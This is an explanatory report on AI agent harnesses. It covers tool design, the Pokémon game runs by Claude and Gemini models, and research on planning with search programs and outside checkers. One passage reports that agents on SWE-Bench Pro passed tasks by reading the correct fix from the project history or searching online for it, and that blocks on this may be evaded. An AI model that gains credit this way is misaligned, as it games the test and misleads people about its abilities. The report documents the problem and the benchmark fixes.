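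Adding more tools carries a risk, because their descriptions take up space in the context window at every step. Descriptions of 100 tools, at 300 tokens each, fill 15% of a 200,000-token window before the agent has done anything. Anthropic recommends letting the model search for tools when it needs them, but the model may never start the search, just as it may never look up stored notes. RepairAgent, a program-repair agent described in *SWE-MILE* (2026), instead limits which tools are available at each stage. SWE-agent's ablations tested the quality of the tools rather than their number, so we can't use them to determine how many is too many.

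A description can also fail to match what the tool does, as with overwriting files in Anthropic's memory tool.

Error messages only help if the model can work out what to change. In 51.7% of SWE-agent's runs, the linter rejected at least one edit. Yang and colleagues report that an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance once one edit had failed. Some files are harder to edit, which would produce part of this drop even if the model understood every message. Still, the agent often edited the same lines repeatedly, and strings of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved tasks.

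A missing message can confuse a model too. Many shell commands print nothing when they work, so SWE-agent adds a message that the command ran successfully without output. This confirms only that the command ran, so an agent that has edited the wrong file will receive the same message.

The last kind of failure raises scores instead of lowering them. A shell gives the agent access to everything in its environment, which in a benchmark can include the answer. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from real projects, and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the benchmark's files included each project's full version history, including the correct fix. Datacurve found in an audit that Claude models had passed some tasks by reading the fix there. CAIS found the same problem in its own runs and saw agents searching for the corrected code online.

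CAIS now hides the original history while the agent works and blocks access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, but warns that more capable models may find other ways around these restrictions. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, takes a more reliable approach. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks are written from scratch and never added to the public projects, so the agent has no published fix to find.

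## What did the Pokémon runs show about memory, critics and tools together?

Most of the experiments described so far changed one component of a harness at a time. Since early 2025, developers have also let language models play Pokémon in public, using memory, critics and tools together for tens or even hundreds of thousands of steps. The developers didn't design these runs as an experiment, but they changed the models and the harnesses at different times, so we can compare the runs as a rough natural experiment.

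Most of the runs used Pokémon Red or Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical games for the handheld Game Boy console. The player walks through towns, caves and buildings, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to fight. To finish the game, the player has to win badges from eight gym leaders, get through a cave called Victory Road and defeat a last series of opponents. An agent that notices an error can nearly always recover from it. If all the player's Pokémon faint, for example, the player "blacks out" and wakes up at the last Pokémon Center they visited, where Pokémon are healed.

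### Claude's harness in early 2025

David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red after the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an analysis of the first version of the stream, describes a harness that ran the usual agent loop and included a knowledge base in the model's input at every step.

Claude had three tools. The first pressed a sequence of buttons and returned a new screenshot, along with text that the harness read from the game's memory, including the character's location and coordinates, the badges and items collected, and the health of each Pokémon. An overlay marked the tiles the character could walk on. With the second tool, a navigator, Claude named a tile on the current screen, and an ordinary program found the shortest path and pressed the buttons. The third let Claude add, change or delete text in its knowledge base, which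 had sections for current status, progress, objectives and inventory.

The context window held 200,000 tokens. When the history passed a set number of turns, the harness replaced it with a summary that Claude wrote, but left the knowledge base unchanged. A second model, which viewers called Critique Claude, then checked the knowledge base for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and sent Claude its comments.

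This harness helped Claude a lot, but it didn't identify what Claude was looking at. Claude once recorded in the knowledge base that it was standing outside the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City. The coordinates were right, but the building was an ordinary house. Claude discovered the mistake a few steps later, when it tried to go in and nothing happened.

Other false notes lasted much longer. Bradshaw (2025), in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, reports that one early run ended after 35,000 steps because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. It kept walking in circles and entering the same buildings. A viewer who described what seems to be the same run in a comment on the post said that, by the end, the knowledge base consisted almost entirely of falsehoods about Claude's progress and how to get further, and Claude was fixated on exploring the southern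 wall of Cerulean City.

For the next run, Claude got a new memory system, with short-term and long-term text files that it could edit and archive. Claude began losing battles on purpose during this run.

### How a lost battle became a strategy

Mt. Moon is a small cave with a few levels, and the player has to cross it to reach Cerulean City. Bradshaw and other viewers followed what happened there live.

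1. After about 25 hours in the cave, Claude lost a battle and blacked out. The game returned it to the Pokémon Center on the near side of the cave.
2. Claude concluded that it had woken up on the far side. The names of the places may have contributed to this, because the roads on both sides of Mt. Moon are called Route 4.
3. Claude added Mt. Moon to its list of completed goals. It also deleted its notes on how to get through the cave, since it no longer seemed to need them.
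4. Whenever Claude found itself in the cave again, it assumed that it had gone backwards and had to leave the way it had come.
5. The critic agreed that Claude had already cleared Mt. Moon and should be able to walk straight to Cerulean City.
6. Claude decided that the quickest way out of the cave was to lose a battle deliberately. It wrote this plan in a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and relied on that file more than on any of its other notes.
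7. It then let its whole team faint at least eight times in a row. Each time it woke up at the Pokémon Center that it took to be past Mt. Moon, so each defeat looked like a success.

Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reported the same false belief. Most of what Claude did next was consistent with that belief, since blacking out would have been a fast way to leave the cave if Claude had already crossed it. But Claude did not consider why eight successful escapes had brought it no closer to Cerulean City.

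Claude reached the city after about 69 hours in and around the cave. According to another commenter on Bradshaw's post, the critic had by then correctly identified that Claude was stuck in a loop, and Claude decided to go through Mt. Moon after all. If so, the critic first reinforced the error and later helped end it.

The previous run, which used the old memory system, had taken 78 hours on Mt. Moon. A nine-hour difference between two single runs is too small to show that the new system helped, and the new system also gave Claude a place to store the blackout strategy.

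### What could have broken the chain?

The text from the game's memory was accurate throughout, but "Route 4" could mean either side of the cave. Claude could have told the two sides apart by comparing the coordinates with a record of where it had first entered the cave, but by then it had deleted its notes on the cave. The navigator couldn't help either, because it only found paths to tiles on the current screen. It could report that a path was blocked, but it couldn't determine that the only road to Cerulean City led through Mt. Moon.

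A stricter rule for the notes might have stopped the error at the third link. Claude could mark the cave as cleared just because it believed it had cleared it. If the harness had kept its own log of every change of location and its cause, the log would have recorded that Claude left the cave by blacking out rather than through an exit. A rule that no goal counts as complete without a log entry to support it would have kept "cleared Mt. Moon" off the list. The harness already read the location at every step, so the log would have taken little extra work.

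The critic was badly placed to catch the false belief, because a critic that reads the agent's notes tends to inherit the agent's errors. It had a much better chance of catching the loop, because it didn't need to know which side of the cave Claude was on to notice that Claude had lost on purpose eight times without reaching anywhere new. Even an ordinary program could have caught the loop by counting blackouts in the same area and raising an alarm at the third.

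Claude also knew enough to correct the error. Its training data contained a lot of text about Pokémon, including the rule that a player who blacks out returns to the last Pokémon Center visited. Claude had not yet visited one beyond Mt. Moon, so it could not have woken up there. But Hershey had instructed it to rely on the knowledge base and not to trust its own knowledge of the game, which was often wrong or unhelpful. Claude therefore relied on a false note even though its own knowledge was correct in this case.

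*Research Notes*, an account of running three models on Pokémon Red in 2025, suggests that models behave this way even without such an instruction. The anonymous player started from a simplified harness that Hershey had published and tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 with nearly the same scaffolding. All three sometimes followed text in their context windows even when it contradicted knowledge they clearly had. For example, they knew that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town, but they often mistook an assistant in his laboratory for him and spent hundreds of steps trying to make progress by talking to the assistant.

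In these trials, better memory for the context could make a model perform worse. Of the three models, o3 kept track of its history best, but it also held most firmly to its earlier statements. After noting the wrong coordinates for some items in the laboratory, it wandered around the wrong spot for hundreds of steps, although the screen showed nothing there. Claude made the same kind of mistake but was more likely to detect that its earlier statements made no sense.

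The player also gave the models a tool for attaching permanent labels to places on the map, which stopped them from forgetting where the Pokémon Center was. Occasionally a model labelled bare ground as an entrance, and the label could distract it for hundreds of steps. A critic, added later, helped more than it hurt, but it sometimes picked up a false belief from the main conversation and repeated it. The account gives no success rates with and without the critic, so this is one careful observer's impression, though it matches what viewers saw at Mt. Moon.

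Accurate information from the harness didn't automatically correct the models either. They sometimes treated the text giving their location as an error, until the player added a stern instruction that the location came directly from the game's memory and was always correct. A log of the kind described above would probably have needed a similar instruction.

### Gemini's harness

On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started a similar stream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. He wrote in *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, his description of the project, that he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. The table compares his finished harness with Claude's.

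| | Claude, early 2025 | Gemini, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Game state | Screenshot, plus text from the game's memory | Screenshot with a grid, plus text from the game's memory |
| Map | Whatever Claude writes down | A text map that a program fills in as Gemini explores |
| Finding a route | A program, for tiles on the current screen | A second Gemini instance, for long routes |
| Long-term record | Notes that Claude writes and edits | Goals and summaries, with no separate notes file |
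| Critic | Reviews the notes after a summary | Reviews the play every 25 turns |
| Special puzzles | No special help | A Gemini instance for boulder puzzles |

*Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) calls the text map a "minimap". Tiles stay hidden until Gemini has seen them, so the map contains no information that a human player would lack. Unlike Claude's notes, the map was written by a program, so Gemini could misread or ignore it but couldn't record a cave as crossed when it hadn't crossed it. Joel Zhang argues that human players build such maps in their heads and that the minimap makes up for a limitation of current models. The same document lists a notes file only as a possible future addition, so Gemini first finished the game without one.

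Two of the tools were sub-agents. One, the pathfinder, planned routes by simulating a search algorithm in its reasoning, without running any code. An example of such an algorithm is breadth-first search, which examines every tile one step away, then every tile two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The other sub-agent handled the puzzles in Victory Road where the player must push boulders onto switches. It tried sequences of pushes in its reasoning until one worked.

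*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints Google's description of the rest of the harness. Gemini kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus others for things like contingency plans and team composition. The harness replaced the history with a summary about every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, a critic called Guidance Gemini reviewed the last 100 actions, pointed out hallucinations and suggested what to do next. Its suggestions came from Gemini's training data, and Joel Zhang warns that they were often incomplete or wrong.

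He built much of this during the game. He added the pathfinder in mid-April, and Gemini then got through a maze where it had been stuck. When he noticed that Gemini invented details while planning routes across several floors, he changed the instructions to discourage such plans. He says he gave only one specific hint, telling Gemini to talk to a guard twice to get a key because of a bug in the game. During the maze he also told Gemini to stay on a particular floor, but it left anyway.

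### What Gemini's wins show

Gemini finished the game on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. Joel Zhang kept the harness unchanged for a second run, which began on 22 May, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, the second run even included a difficult optional dungeon that Gemini had avoided in the first.

The second run is the better evidence because Gemini finished it without a developer adjusting the harness along the way. We can't tell why it took half as long, though. The complete harness was available from the start, but the run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In addition, the harness included an instruction to behave like someone new to the game, which may have reduced the model's hallucinations.

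The report describes an informal ablation in which Joel Zhang removed all screenshots for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well as before. Gemini made poor use of the raw images, so the harness had already turned most of the important visual information into text. The result therefore doesn't show that visual information is unimportant in Pokémon.

The pathfinder is the clearest example of a component solving a problem. It found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150, often while reasoning over more than 100,000 tokens of context. It solved mazes of spinning tiles on the first attempt. Its success also depended on the map that the program maintained, the game-state text, and a model that could carry out a long search in its reasoning.

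Google's report also says that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans when its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, though it can read more than a million at once. The report calls this anecdotal, and nobody ran a controlled comparison, but it fits the finding of Sinha and colleagues that errors in a model's history make further errors more likely. It is also a reason to keep compacting an agent's history even when its context window is far from full.

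Later Gemini models needed less help or did more with it. Joel Zhang's *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a race he ran between the two models in late 2025, in a longer game. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four badges. Both models used Zhang's set-up, so their results are better evidence of a difference between models than a comparison of his stream with Claude's, although each model played only once.

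Joel Zhang also removed parts of the harness over time. By about March 2026, Gemini had finished Pokémon Blue without the minimap, the ready-made pathfinder and boulder agents, or the information about which tiles the character could walk on. It could still write Python scripts, and it used them to build its own route-finding tool in place of the one Zhang had supplied a year earlier.

### From Opus 4.5 to Claude's win

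Hershey's harness remained comparatively simple, so Claude's progress depended more on the model. For most of 2025 there was little new progress. Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 reached the points where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stopped, some of them faster, but got no further in the story. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had later returned to Mt. Moon. According to *Research Notes* (2025), it got stuck there more than 100 times and each time used a move called Dig to return to the entrance.

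Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken 69 hours, or roughly 17,000 steps at the pace Bradshaw estimated. Small changes to the harness can hardly explain such a large difference, though luck may account for part of it. Opus 4.5 recognised doors and important buildings more reliably, noticed sooner when it was repeating itself, and wrote notes it could follow later.

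The sample notes in Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4.6 give some idea of what better note-taking looks like. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was still in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had 10 files and three badges. In one note, Opus 4.6 advised knocking out a plant Pokémon quickly, before it could put an opponent to sleep. In another, it wrote that different entrances to a maze of spinning tiles lead to different places, so it is worth trying them all. A third note records that a certain wall is solid along its whole length and gives the step at which Claude confirmed this.

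Notes of this last kind can save an agent from searching the same place twice, but only if it acts on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also written that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a wall in Mt. Moon, but according to a commenter on Bradshaw's post, it tried the wall again every time it saw it. The commenter also noticed that Claude preferred to visit places its notes mentioned often. That preference is unhelpful when looking for an exit, which is more likely to be somewhere the agent has rarely been. So the models differed in how they used their notes as well as in what they wrote.

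Opus 4.5 still lost a lot of time in two buildings. In the Silph Co. offices, it had to find a key card lying on the floor. It had come to treat items on the ground as worthless, and it often failed to see them or mistook the card for a person. Although the harness labelled such objects, Opus 4.5 rechecked the floors for just over 50,000 steps before it picked up the card on what seemed to be a random visit. It spent another 112,000 steps in the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open some barriers and close others. It couldn't work out which switch changed which barrier, and it kept writing wrong conclusions in its notes.

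In between, Opus 4.5 crossed the Safari Zone, a large area that viewers had expected to stop it, in about 8,000 steps. It searched systematically and kept track of where it had been. It missed one item that it needed much later, but it used its notes to get back quickly. The same memory files thus worked much better for recording places than for working out a rule from what Claude observed.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. Opus 4.5 needed about 200,000, but it spent all but about 37,000 of them in Silph Co. and the mansion, where it got stuck. Those two places therefore account for most of the apparent difference between the models. With only one run each, we can't say how often either model would get stuck there.

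Both models got stuck in Victory Road, a cave whose puzzles require the player to push boulders onto switches that look like slightly unusual floor tiles. Opus 4.5 didn't seem to see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but this method took far too long in the larger rooms, and the model stayed in the cave for months.

Viewers at first blamed this on poor vision. One of them later argued that Opus 4.6 could see the switch as a distinct tile but often treated it as decoration, and rarely tried to find the right tile before moving the boulder. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped it with the following puzzles, but it later deleted the note while tidying its memory files. If this account is right, vision, reasoning and the choice of which notes to keep all contributed to the problem.

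Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Hershey had given it two new tools, one for enlarging part of the screen and one for storing screenshots to look at later. Neither tool seems to have been decisive. The new model could see the switches without enlarging the image, and it only occasionally used stored screenshots. Once, a stored screenshot helped it recognise a Pokémon Center that it had passed by and mistaken for a shop.

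In other changes, Hershey had removed the critic, the hints for interpreting the image, some general advice, and limits on memory files and button presses that were meant to prevent mistakes. Opus 4.7 won without a critic, after earlier versions of Claude had failed with one. It therefore didn't need the critic, but the critic may still have helped the weaker models.

Opus 4.7's notes did help in Victory Road. When it had to solve a puzzle again, it could follow its own record of the solution. After narrowly losing to the final opponent, it also remembered to buy healing items before trying again. Luck helped too, because it had earlier thrown away the item that teaches a Pokémon to use Dig. Previous versions of Claude had often used Dig to escape from a cave when confused, which undid their progress there.

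### FireRed from screenshots alone

At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only vision. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* describes an independent, partial replication and tries to infer from the announcement's wording what the harness left out. Hershey's published starter code sends the model both a screenshot and text from the game's memory. By this reconstruction, Fable 5 played without that text and without the tools for enlarging and storing images that Opus 4.7 had used.

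If so, the model was now doing much of the earlier scaffolding's work itself. A year before, Gemini had played about as well with the images removed, because it depended on the text. However, "vision alone" describes what the model could see of the game and doesn't rule out memory files or summaries. A run this long would probably need something like them to continue past the end of the context window.

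FireRed's graphics may also be easier to interpret than the original's. A commenter on Bradshaw's post recalled being stuck in the first room of Pokémon Red as a child because he didn't recognise the mat at the exit. The makers of FireRed made the mat stand out more. Claude and other models often got stuck in the same room, so a change like this could help them too.

The replication also found evidence of memorisation. Fable 5 wrote down "Oak's Parcel", the name of an item the player has to deliver, 141 turns before the game mentioned it, which shows that the model was drawing on more than the screen. *The Brave Wanderer*, a follow-up by the same writer, attributes half of the model's fluency in FireRed to memorised walkthroughs, though that share is the writer's judgement and was not measured.

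### How far can the runs be compared?

Memorised walkthroughs affect nearly all of these runs. Pokémon Red is one of the most thoroughly documented games, and both Claude and Gemini often referred to facts they hadn't yet encountered in the game. In its first run, Gemini got past Cerulean City partly because it recalled that the exit was behind a tree on the east side. Claude spent a long time looking for that exit. An observer who saw only the two routes might have credited Gemini's map or its critic for the difference.

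The models were worse at recalling how to solve individual puzzles, so progress in places like Victory Road is better evidence of what they could work out for themselves. Their knowledge of the game could also mislead them. Claude knew that Route 4 led to Cerulean City and sometimes concluded from this that it could stay on the road and avoid the cave.

The harnesses changed between runs, and Gemini's also changed during its first run. Nobody has run the older Claude models in the harness Opus 4.7 won with, so we don't know how much of its lead over them came from changes to the harness. The 2025 comparison between Claude and Gemini is even less reliable. By mid-April, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many steps (68,000 against 215,000), but it had the map, and Joel Zhang himself asked people not to treat the streams as a benchmark.

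Step counts aren't directly comparable between runs. Opus 4.7 could press more buttons in a single step than its predecessors, including repeated presses to get through dialogue. One viewer thought it had probably used more button presses than Opus 4.6 to cover the same ground, despite taking fewer steps. It also switched between unfinished tasks more often, which makes it hard to say how many steps each one took.

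Hours are also a poor measure, because they depend on how quickly the company's servers respond and how long the model reasons before each action. Bradshaw compared Claude's progress with a human average of 26 hours for the whole game. A commenter pointed out that this average comes from players who finished the game and then entered their time on a website, so it leaves out everyone who gave up.

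Chance greatly influenced the results, and there are too few runs to average it out. Ten runs of 813 hours each would take 339 days one after the other, and they would be expensive. *Research Notes* puts the cost of playing with the models of early 2025 at about $30 for 2,000 steps, so a run of 100,000 steps would have cost around $1,500. These obstacles are partly why researchers have since built PokéAgent, a standardised benchmark, to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

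Even Hershey doubted that his stream would remain a useful benchmark. He told Engadget that Claude might beat the game after improving at only a small set of skills. Vision's role in Victory Road suggests he was partly right. A model that could see the switches finished the game, but viewers who had followed all the runs did not consider it much more intelligent than the previous model.

A game without published guides would remove at least one of these problems. *The Brave Wanderer* therefore moved the FireRed harness to *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a Chinese translation of a Spanish fan-made game, released in January 2026. Its story covers four regions, one of which is labelled in the game as taking a human player 30 to 35 hours. A model can still use general knowledge of Pokémon, such as which types of creature are weak against water, but it has to discover the map and the order of events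 as it plays.

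## Can scaffolding supply planning?

Builders use the word "planning" for several kinds of support, which leave very different amounts of work to the model. In the Pokémon runs, for example, Gemini's pathfinder and Claude's navigator both gave the agent a route. The Gemini model worked out the route through its own reasoning, while Claude's navigator left the search to an ordinary program.

| Support | Who works out the steps | What it needs |
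|---|---|---|
| A prompt that asks for a plan before the first action | The model | Nothing more |
| A person's written plan | The person | Someone who knows how to do the task |
| A search program | The program | An exact description of the possible actions and their effects |
| A loop in which a checker rejects faulty plans | The model, although the checker has the last word | An exact description of what makes a plan faulty |

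In some harnesses, a separate model instance writes the plan, like the planner agent in Anthropic's coding harness, so a model still does the planning. In tree search, a program tracks possible sequences of moves and picks the one to extend next, but the language model suggests the moves and often predicts their results. If the model predicts a result wrongly, the program searches through situations that can never occur. *PlanU* (2025) describes a tree search that, according to its developers, beat earlier ones on a block-stacking puzzle.

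### A route through a grid

Suppose an agent has to cross a room from A1 to C4, moving one square at a time.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | start | open | wall | open |
| **2** | wall | open | open | open |
| **3** | open | open | wall | open |
| **4** | open | wall | goal | open |

A breadth-first search reaches the squares in this order.

| Moves from the start | New squares |
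|---|---|
| 1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3, C2 |
| 4 | A3, D2 |
| 5 | A4, D1, D3 |
| 6 | D4 |
| 7 | C4 |

For every new square, the program records the square from which it was reached. Following these records back from C4 gives the route: right, down, right, right, down, down, left. No shorter route exists on this map, because the search would have found it in an earlier round.

A model can write this search as code in perhaps 200 tokens, whatever the size of the map. To simulate the search in text, it has to write out every square, check the neighbours and keep track of which squares it has already listed. At 20 tokens a square, the 12 open squares here take 240 tokens, and a map with 1,000 open squares takes 20,000. If the model handles each square correctly 99.9% of the time, it has a 99% chance of making no mistakes on the small map and a 37% chance on the large one. Some mistakes are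 harmless, such as leaving out the dead end at A4, but a mistake about a square on the route can send the agent into a wall.

Now suppose the map is wrong in two places. A locked gate blocks D3, and B4, which the map shows as a wall, is open floor. The program returns the same route. After four moves the agent is at D2 and can't go down. If it marks D3 as blocked and searches again, the program reports no route, which is true of the map but not of the room. The agent could walk through B3 and B4 in five moves, or perhaps find a key to the gate, but neither option is in the program's map.

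The agent still has to notice that it didn't move, decide whether the gate is a permanent obstacle, and work out which walls on the map it has tested. The mistake at D3 shows up as soon as the agent follows the route, but the agent may never discover the one at B4, because every route the program returns avoids that square.

### The case for an outside checker

Search programs can solve much richer problems than this one if someone describes the actions formally. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. If block C sits on block A and the goal is to have A on B, the hand can take C off A, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B. A plan that starts by picking up A is invalid because C is still on top of it.

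In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues released PlanBench, which tests language models on planning problems. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) reports that in early tests, models consistently failed on problems with more than a few blocks, even when prompted to reason step by step. Valmeekam's team also renamed the actions and objects while keeping the rules the same. Renaming makes no difference to a search program, but the language models of the time failed almost completely on the renamed problems.

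Subbarao Kambhampati, one of PlanBench's developers, concluded that the models were recalling plans similar to those in their training data instead of working them out. He and his colleagues argued this in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A model uses about the same computation for each token however hard the problem is, but the work of finding a plan can grow steeply with the problem's size. They also argued that a model can't make up for this by criticising its own plans, because checking a plan takes the same kind of reasoning as making one.

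"LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks" argues that models are good at suggesting plausible plans, so it proposes a design called LLM-Modulo, in which other programs check those plans.

1. The language model proposes a complete plan.
2. Outside critics check it. One critic might go through the plan action by action and test whether each action is possible at that point. Others might check timing or cost.
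3. The harness turns any objections into a new prompt, for example "step 1 fails because C is on top of A".
4. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until the critics accept one or the budget runs out.

Any plan that comes out of this loop follows the rules the critics apply, but the loop can't guarantee that the model will ever propose such a plan. Suppose each proposal is valid with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of at least one valid plan in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With ten attempts, this is 97% if q is 30%, but only about 10% if q is 1%. Useful objections can raise q from one attempt to the next, but the model still has to come up with the plan.

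The critics also need correct rules. If someone describes an action wrongly, the loop can approve an impossible plan or reject a good one, as the grid search did with the wrong map. The rules of a puzzle are short and exact, but those of an office may be spread over policy documents, and the critic would also need a copy of the relevant records to work out what each action would change.

Other researchers have disputed the claim about self-criticism. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) tests a model that criticises its own plans, with no outside checker, on 600 of the same small Blocksworld problems and on the disguised ones. Models that reason at length before they answer pose a more serious challenge to Kambhampati's argument.

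### Disguised and longer problems

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with the best search programs on 360 new problems from eight kinds of puzzle and logistics task. The models received the formal rules but had no tools, so they had to find the whole plan in their own reasoning. A separate program checked every plan. The researchers also tested a disguised version of the problems, in which they replaced all names with random strings.

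| Planner | Ordinary problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a widely used search program | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 fits the pattern Kambhampati described. It solved a few ordinary problems but none in which random strings replaced the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems when the names were replaced. It often worked out from the rules alone which puzzle it had been given, which may have helped it recall a method. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, and on those it still solved all but seven of the problems it had solved with the original names.

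These problems are also far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks. Several of the models' valid plans exceed 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps for a problem involving a set of lifts. But a long plan doesn't always need much search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, a method that works for any number of blocks.

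Relative to the search programs, the models did worst on tasks where they had no such recipe. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. On tasks for a team of planetary rovers, the figures were 16 and 31. The overall lead of 11 problems therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, and they say search programs still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

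The claim that language models can't plan no longer holds for problems like these. Part of Kambhampati's argument about computation also doesn't apply to reasoning models, because they can write more tokens when a problem is harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. The case for an outside checker is still strong, because even the best model failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary problems, and a user without a checker would have to try its plans to find out which were invalid. The search programs needed only one processor core and usually finished within seconds when they succeeded, so a harness that already has a formal description of the problem should normally use a search program.

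### Who gained from human plans?

In most jobs, nobody gives the agent a complete list of rules and facts. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,150 simulated office tasks, such as closing a personnel case or updating a customer's contract. The agent gets a request and a set of policies, and uses database tools to carry out the request. It completes a task only if the final state of the database passes every handwritten check. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 37.4% of the tasks.

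Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, cites this score and adds that giving agents a human-written plan raised performance by 14 to 35 points. The two figures come from different models. Malay and colleagues measured the 14-to-35-point gain on Kimi K2 and two small Qwen models, only in the three hardest areas, and didn't test Opus 4.5 with human plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 16 to 39 points with human plans, so the large effect isn't confined to weak models. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks completed with no plan, with a plan by Sonnet 4.5 and with a plan by a person.

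| Model that did the task | Customer service | IT service | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 7.1 → 19.6 → 42.2 | 12.2 → 18.1 → 29.1 | 8.2 → 17.2 → 34.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.4 → 15.2 → 33.9 | 6.7 → 11.7 → 20.9 | 7.6 → 17.9 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.8 → 16.8 → 37.2 | 5.6 → 12.2 → 23.3 | 7.1 → 19.6 → 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 → 27.4 → 55.7 | 17.6 → 22.2 → 33.3 | 21.6 → 30.4 → 56.5 |

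The last row allows a comparison between two of the kinds of support. When the harness asked Sonnet 4.5 to write a plan first and then follow it, its scores rose by 5 to 11 points. The human plans added another 11 to 28 points. A third set-up, which divided Sonnet's plan among sub-agents, lost about half of the gain in IT service. In customer service and human resources, it scored 16.2% and 18.5%, lower than with no plan. The researchers think dividing the plan hurt scores because later steps in these tasks depend heavily on what earlier steps found and changed.

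They conclude that planning, not tool use, is the main bottleneck. Adding up to 15 irrelevant tools did not hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance, which fits this view. But the human-written plans contained more than the order of steps. Their writers had designed the tasks and carried them out by hand, and the plans explain which policy each action follows from. A plan could therefore give the agent information it would otherwise have had to discover.

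One of Sonnet 4.5's failures shows how much this can matter. The agent had to write a help article for an incident that a colleague had resolved. Two companies in the database each had an incident with the same number, and the search tool returned the wrong one. Its status, description and assigned person all contradicted the request, but the agent linked the article to it anyway. An agent that compared each result with what it expected would avoid this error. A human plan that mentions the duplicate would also prevent it, but then the person has already done the part of planning that depends on noticing a surprise.

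The experiment also has no control like the shuffled policy text that Zhang, Xu and Chen used in their study, in which prewritten plans added an average of 7.17 points. One could test what the order of the steps contributes by giving some agents the same facts and policy references in random order, without any steps.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

Giving Sonnet 4.5 a human plan removed 47% of its failures on the customer-service tasks, 19% on the IT tasks and 45% on the human-resources tasks, but it still failed on 44%, 67% and 43% of those tasks respectively. The small Qwen models still failed on 63% to 79% of the tasks with a human plan. Malay and colleagues therefore overstate how well small models do when they say that these models can carry out a plan faithfully once they have one.

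Sinha and colleagues isolated this second half of the problem in their running-total experiment. The prompt supplied both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (the number for each word), but accuracy fell over successive turns.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward did not lower the score. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but they made more errors as the share in the history rose. Larger models had less trouble with long histories but were no less affected by the errors in them.

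Scaffolding can help by removing earlier turns from the input. This reduced the effect in models that answered without reasoning, while instructing them to check their answers didn't fully eliminate it. The Qwen3 models that reasoned first didn't show the effect, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. A harness for office work can't remove history so freely, because the agent may need to know which incident it opened ten steps ago.

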